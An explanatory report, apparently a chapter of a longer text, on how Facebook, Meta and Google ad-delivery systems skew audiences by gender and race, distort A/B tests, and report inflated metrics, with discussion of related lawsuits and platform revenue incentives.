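For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook ad for a website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. They used the same ad in 191 countries and aimed it at all adults. They offered at most $0.20 per click, except in 29 countries where the ad reached too few people at that price and they raised the limit to as much as $0.60. Facebook showed the ad to over 20% more men than women, and the gap was largest among people in their prime career years.

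Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that fewer women than men saw the careers ad because women cost more to reach. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, there was no shortage of women on Facebook, and the gap was unrelated to how a country scored on women's education, employment or equality. According to slides on the study from the Technology Policy Institute (2017), the bids that platforms suggested to advertisers were about $0.05 higher for women. The careers website was competing with retailers, which have a reason to pay more to reach women because women make many household purchases. At one online shop, women who clicked on an ad were also more likely than men to buy something.

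The website paid almost the same for men's and women's clicks. The slides give an average of $0.09 for both, while Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* gives about 12 cents, with women's clicks costing a tiny fraction of a cent more. These averages are weak evidence against the price explanation because an advertiser pays only for the auctions it wins. With a low limit on its bids, the website would have reached the women whose ad views were cheap and lost the auctions for the rest, so its average cost is a poor guide to what reaching the others would have cost.

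Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the effect of price more directly by running one ad to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ad at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. An advertiser that cut its budget could therefore change who saw its ad without knowing it.

### What the system infers from a picture

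Ali and colleagues then kept the budget the same and changed the ad. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men on average, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% women, though the researchers targeted neither by gender. The picture made most of the difference. When the ads had no picture or text, only a link, the audience was 48% men for a bodybuilding website and 40% men for a fashion website.

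The system could have learned this from the first few viewers, or it could have predicted it from the picture. To find out, the researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent. Viewers saw a white square, but the image data was still in the file. When the ads were open to all US users, the audience was about 58% men for the invisible "masculine" pictures and about 44% men for the "feminine" ones. Viewers couldn't have caused this gap, because the ads looked identical to them. Facebook's software must have classified the images and used the result to choose an audience.

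The researchers also advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers built an audience from North Carolina voter records, with white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then use Facebook's report of where people saw each ad to estimate how many viewers were Black or white. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours, with the same budget and audience, and were optimised for clicks.

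| Job | Who saw the ads |
| --- | --- |
| Lumber worker | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |

These are some of the most extreme results. Other advertisers' bids can't explain the differences between jobs, because every ad faced the same competition for the same people.

The audiences for ads for houses and flats ranged from 51% to over 72% Black. A plain ad that only linked to Google also reached an audience that was about 72% Black, so a high share of Black viewers doesn't by itself show that the system predicted an ad would suit them. The gap of about 20 percentage points between housing ads is better evidence that their content affected who saw them.

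A skewed audience for a job ad might also reflect who is qualified. If more men have worked in forestry, a system looking for suitable applicants would show men more lumber jobs. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, controls for qualifications by comparing pairs of ads for similar jobs at companies whose workforces had different shares of men and women. Both ads in a pair ran at the same time and targeted the same audience. Qualifications should affect both ads equally, but on Facebook the people shown each ad still differed by gender in ways qualifications could not explain. The researchers did not find such a difference on LinkedIn.

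Audits of ad delivery can miss racial skew because many outside auditors have to infer race from other data, and their errors can hide real differences. In a worked example from *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), these errors reduce a true difference of 7 percentage points between two ads to 2, which is not statistically significant. An audit that finds no skew is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds some.

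### A state agency that wanted equal reach

Corpus and Koenecke (2026) describe the clearest case of an advertiser's settings working against its goal in *Into the Unknown*. They worked with a US state agency that advertised a website for small business owners on Google Search. Women own fewer businesses than men, and the agency wanted its ads to reach both equally to avoid widening the gap.

A marketing firm set up two campaigns with the same text, keywords and daily budget. It had Google maximise clicks in one and conversions in the other, where a conversion meant a second click on a useful link within the website. Among people whose gender Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign over 31 weeks in 2024. The click campaign skewed towards men consistently from week to week, while the gender split in the conversion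 campaign moved back and forth.

Men were more likely to click on the ad, and women were slightly more likely to convert after seeing it, so a system that maximises clicks would get more of them by showing the ad to more men. Corpus and Koenecke offer this only as a hypothesis for the difference between the two campaigns, because they could not see how Google chose between searches. Even if more men than women search for business advice, that can't explain the difference, since both campaigns used the same keywords.

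They then tried to correct the skew by splitting the budget equally between campaigns for men and campaigns for women. Google doesn't let advertisers target people of unknown gender separately, and leaving them out could exclude more poor and non-binary people. The researchers therefore ran some campaigns for one gender alone and others for one gender plus the unknown group.

| Set-up | Men's share of impressions, maximising clicks | Men's share of impressions, maximising conversions |
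| --- | --- | --- |
| Original campaign | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| Split, including unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| Split, excluding unknown users | 52.2% | 52.6% |

When the campaigns optimised for clicks and excluded unknown users, the agency spent almost exactly half its money on men. Men still got more than half the impressions because women cost more to reach. Including unknown users barely changed the skew, and the small improvement is well within the margin of error. The split ran for only six weeks, so the estimates are less precise than those for the original campaigns. The split also raised the cost per impression, especially when the campaigns excluded unknown users. The agency could have moved more money towards women, but it would have had to keep adjusting the amounts as prices changed.

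Optimising for conversions would have done more to equalise reach than a split. The conversion campaign came within two percentage points of equal reach without one, although nobody had designed it to, and another campaign might not get the same result.

### When skew is proxy gaming

The agency's click campaign is an example of proxy gaming. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but the system could get more clicks by favouring men. The harm was modest, as women saw about 18% fewer ads than men. Neundorf and Öztürk had a more serious problem. They wanted survey respondents who resembled the population, but their Meta ads brought in many older male graduates.

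For a shop that only wants profit, however, a mostly male audience is efficient if each pound of advertising really does sell more of its running shoes to men than to women. An equal split would then lose sales.

Skew can still cost such a shop money if the system is maximising the wrong event, just as the language company lost money on cheap sign-ups. The women in Lambrecht and Tucker's study were probably expensive to advertise to partly because they bought more, so a system optimising for cheap clicks would tend to show them fewer ads.

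Job and housing ads raise the separate issue of discrimination. An employer might be happy with a 90% male audience if it filled the vacancies cheaply. The system would be serving the employer's goal, so it would be misleading to call this proxy gaming. But women who never saw the ad would have lost a chance to apply, and US anti-discrimination law can protect them whatever the employer wanted.

### Meta's rules for housing, job and credit ads

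To settle several lawsuits, Facebook had agreed by 2019 to stop letting advertisers choose people by age, gender or ZIP code for housing, job and credit ads. This prevents an employer from deliberately excluding women, but the delivery system can still show the ad mostly to men.

Federal law prevents employers from correcting this imbalance with separate campaigns for men and women. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run such campaigns so that both would see the careers ad equally often, but the platform rejected them because an employer may not aim a job ad at only one gender.

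After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta changed the delivery system itself. It introduced its Variance Reduction System for housing ads in 2023 and later extended it to job and credit ads, according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). The system regularly checks who has seen an ad and raises or lowers Meta's bids to bring the audience closer to a target. Let $e_g$ be group $g$'s share of all the ads that the eligible people saw in the past 30 days, and $d_g$ its share of the impressions of this particular ad. The settlement defines variance as

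$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

An ad has a gender variance of 10% if, for example, women usually receive 50% of ads but 60% of that one, and men receive the other 40%. The settlement required Meta to keep variance to 10% or less by gender in 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and by estimated race in 81.0% of them.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside with 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf equipment, hair products and insurance. They labelled one ad in each pair as housing to turn the system on. They used half the pairs to measure variance by race and half to measure variance by gender. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender had less room to improve, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18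 pairs.

Outsiders can't see Meta's target, so the researchers estimated it as the average audience of the ads that had the system turned on. This made the test partly circular, because it makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. Even so, the system clearly made the audiences of very different ads more alike.

With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, the system reached fewer people in both of the groups it was balancing. Meta could meet the target this way because the rule concerns each group's share and doesn't require anyone to see more ads.

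The rule has other gaps. It counts impressions rather than people, so if men and women normally receive equal numbers of ads, an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance by gender. It also gives small and large campaigns equal weight. In a sample of political ads studied by Imana and colleagues, the largest 19% had 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could leave most impressions unadjusted and still meet the 81% target for race. The researchers do not show that Meta has done this, but the outside reviewer would have trouble ruling it out because it checks figures Meta supplies.

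The voluntary extension of Meta's system to job and credit ads seems much weaker. Without the system, the hair-product ad reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black. Labelling it as a housing ad reduced this to 43% or 44%, close to the estimated target of 42%, but labelling it as a job or credit ad reduced it only to between 55% and 60%. These results come from one ad and three audiences, so the system may do better with real job ads.

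In another 36 comparisons, Imana and colleagues divided $20 equally between four campaigns, one for each combination of Black or white and male or female. In most of them, this reached more people in every group than one $20 campaign with Meta's system turned on. This is compatible with Corpus and Koenecke's finding that splitting was more expensive than doing nothing, because Imana and colleagues compared splitting with another remedy, Meta's system. Housing and job advertisers can't split their own campaigns by gender on Meta, so Meta would have to do it for them. Meta's system also doesn't help advertisers on Google, or those whose idea of fair reach differs from the settlement's.

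### Two ads in one test, two audiences

A delivery system that chooses a different audience for each picture also complicates A/B tests. Suppose an advertiser wants to know which of two pictures works better. The platform randomly divides people into those who may see ad A and those who may see ad B, but the delivery system still chooses who in each group actually sees the ad. Because it chooses separately for each ad, the two ads can reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery.

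Braun and Schwartz (2024) encountered this while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff, as they describe in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*. In summer 2018 they tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city. Twelve promoted jobs as a data analyst, a patrol officer or an officer in the domestic violence unit, and two promoted local charities. The city hoped to use the results for posters and job fairs as well as online ads.

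Over three weeks, 96,150 people saw the ads. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the ads for the domestic violence unit, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw the patrol ads, which had a male officer in the foreground. The gap was wider in impressions, which count repeated views. Based on figures in the paper's appendix, women accounted for about 58% of impressions for the domestic violence unit ads and about 48% for the patrol ads.

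A gender gap of five percentage points between the two audiences is not very large, and the researchers could have corrected for it if nothing else had differed. But the delivery system uses far more information than it reports to advertisers. The two audiences might also have differed in their interest in police work or in changing jobs, and Braun and Schwartz had no way to check.

### How the better ad can lose

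Suppose the language company from the earlier examples tests an ad with a picture of a beach against one with a picture of an office. Some people who see the ads are casual learners, and others need a language for work and are much more likely to sign up. The beach ad works better on both groups, but the system predicts that the office ad suits people learning for work and shows it to more of them.

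| | Beach ad | Office ad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casual learners who see it | 600 | 300 |
| Their sign-up rate | 2% | 1% |
| People learning for work who see it | 400 | 700 |
| Their sign-up rate | 12% | 10% |
| Sign-ups in the test | 60 | 73 |
| Sign-ups if 500 of each type had seen it | 70 | 55 |

The office ad wins the test by 73 sign-ups to 60, even though everyone responds better to the beach ad. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The company can't detect it, because the platform reports only the totals.

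To see how much the mix of people matters, let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the shares of each ad's audience who are learning for work, with A for the beach and B for the office. Let $h_A$ and $l_A$ be the beach ad's sign-up rates among work learners and casual learners, and let $r_A^*$ be the overall rate it would have had with the office ad's audience. The difference between the two results is then

$$r_A - r_B = (r_A^* - r_B) + (q_A - q_B)(h_A - l_A)$$

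The first term compares the ads on the same people. The beach ad would have had a rate of 9.0% with the office ad's audience, so this term is 9.0% − 7.3%, or 1.7 percentage points in the beach ad's favour. The second term is the effect of reaching different people, which is (0.4 − 0.7) × 10, or −3 points. The two terms add up to −1.3 points, so the beach ad's rate is 1.3 points lower than the office ad's.

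If both types of people responded equally to the beach ad, the second term would be zero and the skew would do no harm. Here the types differ a lot, but the office ad wins only if its share of work learners is more than 17 points higher than the beach ad's. The gender gap in Detroit was much smaller than that. A reversal therefore requires either a large hidden difference between the audiences or two ads of nearly equal quality, which is common when ads differ only in a headline or picture.

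Braun and Schwartz give a similar numerical example and point out that a test can make reversals more likely. Outside a test, the system might detect that an ad is weak and stop showing it. During a test it has to keep showing both ads, so it may show the weaker one to the people most likely to respond to it. Braun and Schwartz demonstrate the reversal with calculations and simulations. Their Detroit experiment shows that the ads reached different audiences, but not that the wrong ad won.

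### How common divergent delivery is

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) used Meta's internal data to measure the problem across 3,204 lift tests and 181,890 A/B tests. They compared the audiences on 86 characteristics. Fourteen were facts such as age, gender and type of phone, and the other 72 were numbers Meta's system uses to summarise a person when it ranks ads.

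For each characteristic, the researchers divided the difference between the two groups' averages by that characteristic's standard deviation and counted results above 0.2 as meaningful. For gender, 0.2 is roughly the difference between an audience that is 45% women and one that is 55%. Only 0.16% of the differences in the lift tests were that large, compared with 22% in the A/B tests.

Lift tests avoid the problem because the system picks people for the control group in the same way as for the test group, and withholds the ad just before it would be shown. This supports the lift tests discussed earlier, including those that compared purchase and click optimisation. Two lift tests of different ads still aren't comparable, because each measures its ad's effect on the people the system chose for that ad.

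The figure of 22% overstates how often the system alone is responsible, because many advertisers use A/B tests to compare different audiences or budgets on purpose. The researchers therefore looked at 46,912 tests in which both sides had the same goal, audience, budget and bid settings:

| Goal of both ads | Differences above 0.2 | Differences that are statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
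| Awareness | 5% | 18% |
| Conversions | 14% | 32% |

Chance alone would make about 5% of the differences statistically significant. The conversion tests were smaller on average, so some of their large differences may be due to chance. But small samples also make statistical significance harder to reach, and the conversion tests still had far more differences that were significant. The audiences seem to differ most when the system selects people likely to take a particular action, which is what most advertisers in this position want it to do.

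### Whether advertisers can prevent it

Burtch and colleagues argue that careful settings can largely remove the imbalance. Both ads should aim to reach as many people as possible, with the same budget, bids, schedule and audience. The advertiser, not Meta, should choose where the ads appear, and each person should see an ad about once. Only three tests in the main sample came close to these conditions, and the researchers found 17 more by searching two years of data. These groups of tests showed no statistically significant imbalance overall, and neither did a test of five pictures that one of the researchers had run with these settings.

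Twenty-one tests are not many, and Braun and Schwartz doubt that any settings can guarantee balanced audiences. The test with transparent pictures partly supports their doubt, because Ali and colleagues asked Facebook to maximise reach and the audiences still differed by gender. That test was several years older and did not follow all of the newer advice, so it doesn't refute Burtch and colleagues, but it suggests that asking for reach is not enough by itself.

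Three of the five researchers on the newer study are full-time Meta employees who own its stock, and a fourth works there part-time. Their access let them examine characteristics that no outsider can see, and their main finding about A/B tests is unflattering to Meta. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, and outsiders can check it only by age and gender. The researchers suggest checking both, and distrusting an A/B test if the $t$-statistic for either (the difference divided by its standard error) exceeds 1.5.

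Following the advice also has a drawback. An ad optimised for reach isn't targeted at the people most likely to buy, so the picture that wins the test may not be the one that would sell most in an ordinary campaign.

### When the combined result is what the advertiser wants

Meta's researchers reply that divergent delivery is intentional and often useful. If the language company only wants to know which ad to run on Meta next month, it should choose the office ad. The company can't buy the beach ad with the office ad's audience, because Meta's system chooses who sees each ad. In an ordinary campaign, the system will probably show each ad to much the same people as it did in the test, so the office ad will bring in more sign-ups.

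Braun and Schwartz agree, and advise advertisers with this goal to keep using A/B tests. They add that the test is only a reliable guide if the system behaves the same way afterwards, which isn't certain because it keeps learning. The result is also much less useful where Meta's system doesn't choose the viewers. They describe a Fortune 500 company that tests pictures and messages online and uses the results for television. If the language company put the office picture on a billboard, it could be using the ad that everyone likes less.

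An advertiser who wants the combined result still has to check what the test measures. Burtch and colleagues note that Meta's A/B tests count attributed conversions, so an ad can win because the system showed it mainly to people who would have bought anyway. In the earlier example of the shop's two campaigns, the one aimed at loyal customers would have won an A/B test, even though it lost $1,000.

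## Inflated reports of results

The shop that advertised to its loyal customers lost $1,000 even though every purchase in its report was real. Advertisers can also lose money because the report is wrong or easy to misread. The platform that sells the ads also reports their results, and advertisers can check only some of its numbers against their own records. Meta has faced two class actions and a former manager's tribunal claim over such numbers, and in 2026 it tightened a definition that even specialists had misunderstood.

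### When a wrong number becomes proxy gaming

A platform may calculate a number wrongly, or calculate it correctly under a generous definition that few advertisers know about. If its staff know that the number misleads advertisers and keep quiet to sell more ads, that is deceit, even if the number began as an honest error.

Inflated results become proxy gaming only when someone or something selects for the inflated number, because a wrong number that nobody uses doesn't change who sees an ad. The delivery system may learn from the number and look for more of whatever it overrates, or the advertiser may move its budget to the ads that score best.

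The effect of inflation also depends on whether it is even. If a platform overstates purchases by 20% for every ad and every viewer, a system that maximises purchases for a fixed budget would still choose the same people, because multiplying every $v_n$ by 1.2 leaves the order of $v_n/d_n$ unchanged. The advertiser might still spend too much on the platform, or move money away from a rival platform that reports accurately. But if the platform overstates some ads by 50% and others not at all, money will also move towards the wrong ads.

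### Facebook's video viewing times

In 2016 Facebook admitted that it had overstated how long people watched videos on average. Advertisers had taken the figure to be the total viewing time divided by the number of views. According to Gibbs Law Group's *Facebook Video Metrics Lawsuit Settlement*, a page by lawyers who sued the company, Facebook used the right total but divided it only by the views that had lasted at least three seconds. If $s$ is the share of views that ended sooner, then

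$$\frac{\text{reported average}}{\text{true average}} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

The original news report put the inflation at 60% to 80%. The advertisers who sued later said it was 150% to 900%, Fortune (2019) reported. By the formula, about 38% to 44% of views ended within three seconds if the lower range is right, and 60% to 90% did if the higher range is right.

The formula also shows that the error flattered the worst videos most. Here are two invented ones:

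| | Video A | Video B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views of 1 second | 200 | 800 |
| Longer views | 800, of 10 seconds each | 200, of 15 seconds each |
| Total viewing time | 8,200 seconds | 3,800 seconds |
| True average | 8.2 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Reported average | 10.3 seconds | 19 seconds |

An advertiser who compared the reported averages would have moved money to video B, which lost four in five viewers almost immediately. That would be proxy gaming, with the advertiser unknowingly doing the optimising. The plaintiffs argued more generally that companies use such statistics to decide which campaigns to expand or stop. This is plausible, but no court tested it, and nobody seems to have measured how much money advertisers moved because of the error. There is even less reason to think that the error affected the delivery system, since the lawyers' account concerns only the averages that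 advertisers saw.

Facebook said the mistake had not affected billing, according to MediaPost's *Facebook To Pay $40 Million To Settle Lawsuit Over Inflated Video Metrics*. The advertisers argued that the figures had pushed up prices by making video ads look more valuable than they were.

After seeing Facebook's internal records, the advertisers added a fraud claim and called the inflation "far from an honest mistake". Facebook said the suit was "without merit" but agreed in 2019 to pay $40 million. The case ended on 26 June 2020 with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order and Judgment Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020). The settlement covered more than a million advertisers who had bought video ads between February 2015 and September 2016. After $12 million in lawyers' fees and about $738,000 in costs, the average payment was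 at most about $27, though advertisers who had spent more received more. Facebook had already admitted the error, but because it settled, no court decided whether it had also deceived advertisers.

### Accounts counted as people

The second class action, *DZ Reserve v. Meta*, concerns "Potential Reach", a number Meta showed advertisers as they set up a campaign, before they bought anything. Meta described it as an estimate of how many people the ad could reach with the chosen settings, but it was really an estimate of accounts. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), explains that accounts always outnumbered people, because businesses and clubs have accounts, some people have several, and some accounts are fake. Meta had worked to remove fakes and duplicates and had stopped counting accounts that had not been shown an ad in the past 30 days, but accounts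 still outnumbered people.

The two sides disagree about how large the gap was. The *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025) from Cohen Milstein, the advertisers' law firm, says that their statistician found an average inflation of about 50% worldwide and 35% to 50% in the US, with at least 10% for every advertiser. The firm's web page on the case, *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, gives an earlier estimate of 200% to 400%, with young adults in Chicago as an example. All these figures come from the advertisers' side. The estimate of at least 10% has the best support, because the brief also quotes Meta's head of analytics as writing that fake and duplicate accounts made up more than 10% of the company's overall count of "people".

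Meta argues that Potential Reach was only an estimate and that it told advertisers so. From September 2017 it stated that the number was not designed to match census figures, and in June 2020 it added that the estimate depended on how many accounts each person used. The appeal court was not persuaded that these notices made the metric clear, because neither plainly stated that the number measured accounts.

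At the least, Meta used a generous definition under a misleading label. The advertisers allege that Meta also deceived them. According to their brief, a proposal to reduce the inflation failed because of its likely effect on revenue, and the product manager responded that this was "revenue we should have never made". The quotation is damaging if taken at face value, but the advertisers' lawyers selected it, and no jury has yet heard Meta's answer.

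The brief also contains the best evidence in any of the four cases that an inflated number changed budgets. It quotes an internal Meta message according to which, if the company had overstated the number of real people in some groups, "there is no question that impacted budget allocations". Meta disputes this. Its expert Catherine Tucker, who co-wrote the study of the science careers ad, is due to testify that advertisers did not use Potential Reach to set their budgets.

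Meta's other defence is that advertisers paid only for the clicks or impressions they got, whatever the Potential Reach figure was. The advertisers reply that bigger budgets raise auction prices for everyone. The autobidding formula supports this argument, because a system with more money to spend has a lower cut-off $\lambda$, so its bid for each impression, $v_n/\lambda$, is higher. Even a company that never looked at Potential Reach could have paid more because its competitors looked at it and raised their budgets. How much more is harder to say. The advertisers' lawyers claim that 11 million advertisers overpaid by billions of dollars, but that figure depends on a chain of estimates, starting with a survey of how advertisers would have reacted to a more accurate number.

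Higher prices for everyone are a real harm, but they would be proxy gaming only if the inflated figures also drew money towards the wrong audiences. This could have happened, because the gap between accounts and people varied from campaign to campaign, and an advertiser choosing the larger of two audiences might have picked the one with more duplicate accounts. The brief doesn't show that advertisers did so, or that Potential Reach influenced which viewers the delivery system chose.

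The case has still not reached a jury. In March 2024 the appeal court allowed the claims for damages to go ahead as a class action, without deciding whether they were true. One of the three judges dissented because she thought too many questions would have different answers for different advertisers. The two businesses leading the case illustrate her point, since one spent over $1 million on Meta ads and the other about $379.

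The trial was due to start on 14 October 2025, but the judge cancelled the date during that month's US government shutdown. Meta had meanwhile asked him to send most of the advertisers to private arbitration. He refused on 2 December, and his *Order re Arbitration* (2025) states that Meta had given up its right to arbitrate by fighting the case in court for seven years. Meta appealed. MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid* reported in spring 2026 that the appeal court had not yet set a hearing date. In late November 2026, Cohen Milstein still listed the case as current, with the December 2025 order as the latest ruling. As of December 2026, the appeal appears to be undecided and the trial has no date.

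### Returns that included tax and shipping

Shops ads let people buy products without leaving Facebook or Instagram. Samujjal Purkayastha, a product manager who worked on them from March 2022 until Meta dismissed him in February 2025, alleges that the company overstated their ROAS. According to PPC Land, he told an employment tribunal in London that Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue for Shops ads but left them out for its ordinary ads, as Google does. He said Meta's own data scientists found in early 2024 that this inflated ROAS by 17% to 19%, and that Meta had not told advertisers about the difference.

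Suppose a shop spends $50 on ads for each sale of a $100 product, and the customer also pays $10 for shipping and $8 in tax. The shop's true return on ad spend (ROAS) is 2, but a report that counts all $118 gives 2.36. The Shops ads would then look 18% better than an ordinary campaign that had the same true ROAS but was reported without shipping and tax.

Advertisers choosing between the two products could plausibly have moved their budgets for this reason, because many of them compare campaigns by ROAS, but the reports of the claim don't show how many did. They also don't show whether the delivery system learned from the inflated revenue. If it did, a shop that set a minimum ROAS of 2 could have ended up with a true return of about 1.7. The system would also have slightly favoured small orders, because a $10 shipping fee adds 40% to a $25 order and only 5% to a $200 one.

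If Purkayastha is right, the only place the number clearly mattered was inside Meta. Internal reports put the share of Shops ads that outperformed ordinary campaigns at 70% to 80%, well above the team's target of 60%. Without the shipping and taxes, he said, the team had missed that target. That would also be proxy gaming, but by the people who ran the product, and the goal they missed was Meta's rather than an advertiser's.

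Purkayastha also alleges that Meta raised the bids of Shops ads by up to 100% so that they would win more auctions. In the invented auction described earlier, doubling the shoe shop's bid would raise its total value from 2.0p to 3.6p, enough to beat the language course's 2.2p. Such a subsidy would directly change who saw which ad whether or not the reported returns were inflated, so it is a separate allegation and doesn't show that the delivery system was exploiting a flawed count.

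Meta rejects the allegations. Mumbrella's *'A crack in the wall'* quotes the company as saying it has "full confidence in our performance review processes", which seems to be about how it assesses its staff and doesn't explain how it calculated ROAS.

Purkayastha's claim is for unfair dismissal, as AdNews' *Meta accused of inflating 'Shops Ads' metric* (2025) points out, so the tribunal could decide why Meta dismissed him without settling what advertisers should have been told. The only decision published so far, the Employment Tribunals' *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (2025), rejected his request for interim relief on 20 August 2025. Interim relief would have protected his job or pay until the full hearing. Tribunals grant it only when a claim looks likely to succeed, so the refusal was a setback but not a finding that his allegations were false. No final ruling appears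 to have followed by December 2026.

### Likes and shares counted as clicks

Platforms credit an ad with the conversions that follow within an attribution window, a set period after someone sees or clicks on the ad. Meta's default has been seven days after a click and one day after a view without a click. The click window is longer because a click is supposed to be better evidence that the ad had an effect.

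Meta can report a conversion as click-through even when the person never clicked a link to the advertiser's website. Jon Loomer, who has written about Facebook advertising since 2012, describes in *Uncovering the Reality of Meta Click Attribution* how he tested this with an ad that had no link. The ad asked people to click on the picture, open a new browser tab, type in an address and press a button on that page. Meta credited the ad with 33 conversions and classified all of them as click-through. Its documentation later confirmed that clicks could include likes, shares and saves. Most advertisers, including Loomer for a decade, had assumed that a click meant a click on the link to their website.

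The test shows what the definition was, but not how often it affected the reported results. Loomer thinks such conversions were usually a very small minority, because clicking almost anywhere on a typical ad opens the advertiser's website. He expects more of them when a company advertises to people who already know it. For example, a subscriber to a shop's mailing list might click "like" on its ad out of goodwill and buy something four days later because of an email, and the ad would get the credit.

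On 3 March 2026 Meta announced that only link clicks would count towards click-through attribution for campaigns aimed at website or in-store conversions. Purchases that follow a like, share or save now count as engage-through attribution, as do purchases by people who watched enough of a video ad. Meta also cut the required viewing time from 10 seconds to 5. The table shows how the changes affect a purchase made within a day of seeing an ad.

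| What the buyer did | Old category | New category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked on the link | Click-through | Click-through |
| Liked the ad | Click-through | Engage-through |
| Watched 6 seconds of a long video ad | View-through | Engage-through |
| Saw the ad and did nothing | View-through | View-through |

All four purchases still appear somewhere in Meta's reports. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta justified the shorter viewing time by saying that 46% of online purchases from its Reels videos happen within the first two seconds of attention. But someone who buys after two seconds may well have been planning to buy anyway, so the figure is a poor reason to give the ad more credit.

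In January 2026 Meta had also removed the seven-day and 28-day windows for views without a click from the data feed that outside reporting tools use. Meta did not change how it bills advertisers in March, and it faced no lawsuit and admitted no error. In AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Way To Measure Social Engagement*, a Meta representative said that advertisers had struggled to see how social engagement showed up in their Google Analytics reports. The old count is best described as a generous definition that Meta explained badly. Meta doesn't seem to have published how many conversions moved from one category to another, so the size of the gap is unknown. The new definition is clearer, but a purchase that follows a link click might still have happened anyway.

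Of the four cases, this is the one where the report affects the delivery system most directly. PPC Land writes that Meta trains its bidding on reported conversions, and Loomer worries that the loose count can "pollute" the optimisation. If they are right, the mailing-list subscriber's purchase would have trained the system to find more people who like the shop's ads and were going to buy from it anyway. The count would have risen without the shop gaining any customers, even if nobody at Meta or the shop intended it.

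This is still only plausible, because neither source measured it. Lift tests of similar campaigns before and after the change could show whether the loose count had lost advertisers any real customers, but none seems to have been published. It is also unclear whether the system's behaviour changed in March. When Meta announced the new definitions, Jonathan Snow, who co-founded a marketing agency, asked on LinkedIn whether the optimisation would change along with the reports. If it didn't, advertisers now have a stricter count of clicks from a system that still targets the same people.

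## The platform's own interests and the advertiser's loss of control

When the language company and the shoe shop compete for the same Instagram slot, Meta's software sets both bids, and Meta runs the auction and keeps the winner's money. A human agent who represented both buyers and the seller in one sale would have an obvious conflict of interest. A delivery system in this position could miss an advertiser's goal even if the advertiser had picked the perfect event to count.

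### Revenue in the bidding formula

Platforms rarely publish how they weigh their own revenue against advertisers' results. *PlatformBid* is more open about it than most. Several of its authors work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that sells ads, and Yang and colleagues write that a platform's bidding algorithms should serve its total revenue as well as advertisers' conversions. To the usual limits on budget and cost per action, they add a constraint for each of the platform's own objectives:

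$$\sum_i e_{il} \le O_l$$

Here $e_{il}$ is the effect of impression $i$ on the platform's objective $l$, and $O_l$ is a threshold that the platform sets. In their example, total revenue must be at least what a baseline bidding method would have earned. If $r_i$ is the revenue from impression $i$ and $R_0$ is the baseline revenue, the rule is $\sum_i r_i \ge R_0$.

This constraint often does advertisers no harm. Suppose a platform's advertisers pay £1 million for 100,000 purchases, and its engineers find a way to get the same purchases for £900,000. If the advertisers have fixed budgets and more purchases are available at the new price, the software spends the other £100,000 on about 11,000 extra purchases, and revenue stays the same. But if there are no more purchases worth buying, the advertisers would keep the £100,000 and revenue would fall by 10%, so the constraint rules out the better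 method.

Yang and colleagues saw something similar in their simulations, where the advertisers' bidding programs sometimes lowered their bids together. They treat this as collusion that would hurt the platform, and prevent it with a minimum price of 80% of the lowest winning price in the original data. Software that worked only for advertisers would have no reason to prevent lower prices. Minimum prices are normal in auctions, but it is unusual for the seller to also write the buyers' bidding software.

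The paper is good evidence that engineers at one large platform regard revenue as a legitimate part of the bidding problem. It doesn't show that Meta or Google uses such a constraint, or what it would cost advertisers if they did. Even in its experiments, the learning algorithms get their reward from conversions alone, and revenue matters mainly through the minimum price and how the researchers compare algorithms.

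However, that comparison could be enough to protect revenue. A company that tests many bidding methods and deploys only those that keep revenue up will end up with software that favours the platform, even if the software's objective doesn't include revenue.

In a 13-day test on Kuaishou's live-streaming ads, a new method, BidFlow, raised ad spending by 0.30% and "target cost", which the researchers treat as a measure of conversions, by 0.68%. So the platform earned slightly more, and advertisers got slightly more for each yuan. Kuaishou has since deployed the method fully.

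### Where the interests meet and part

An advertiser that makes money from its ads will usually buy more of them, and one that keeps losing money will eventually leave, so platforms have a strong reason to deliver good results. Yang and colleagues reflect this in their main score, which penalises an algorithm for exceeding an advertiser's target cost per action because broken targets "erode advertiser trust". Exceeding the target by 25% cuts the score by 36%.

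But advertisers can only react to losses they notice. Every report shows the cost per counted action, but not the share of conversions that the ads caused. eBay kept buying search ads that probably lost money until its own economists ran an experiment.

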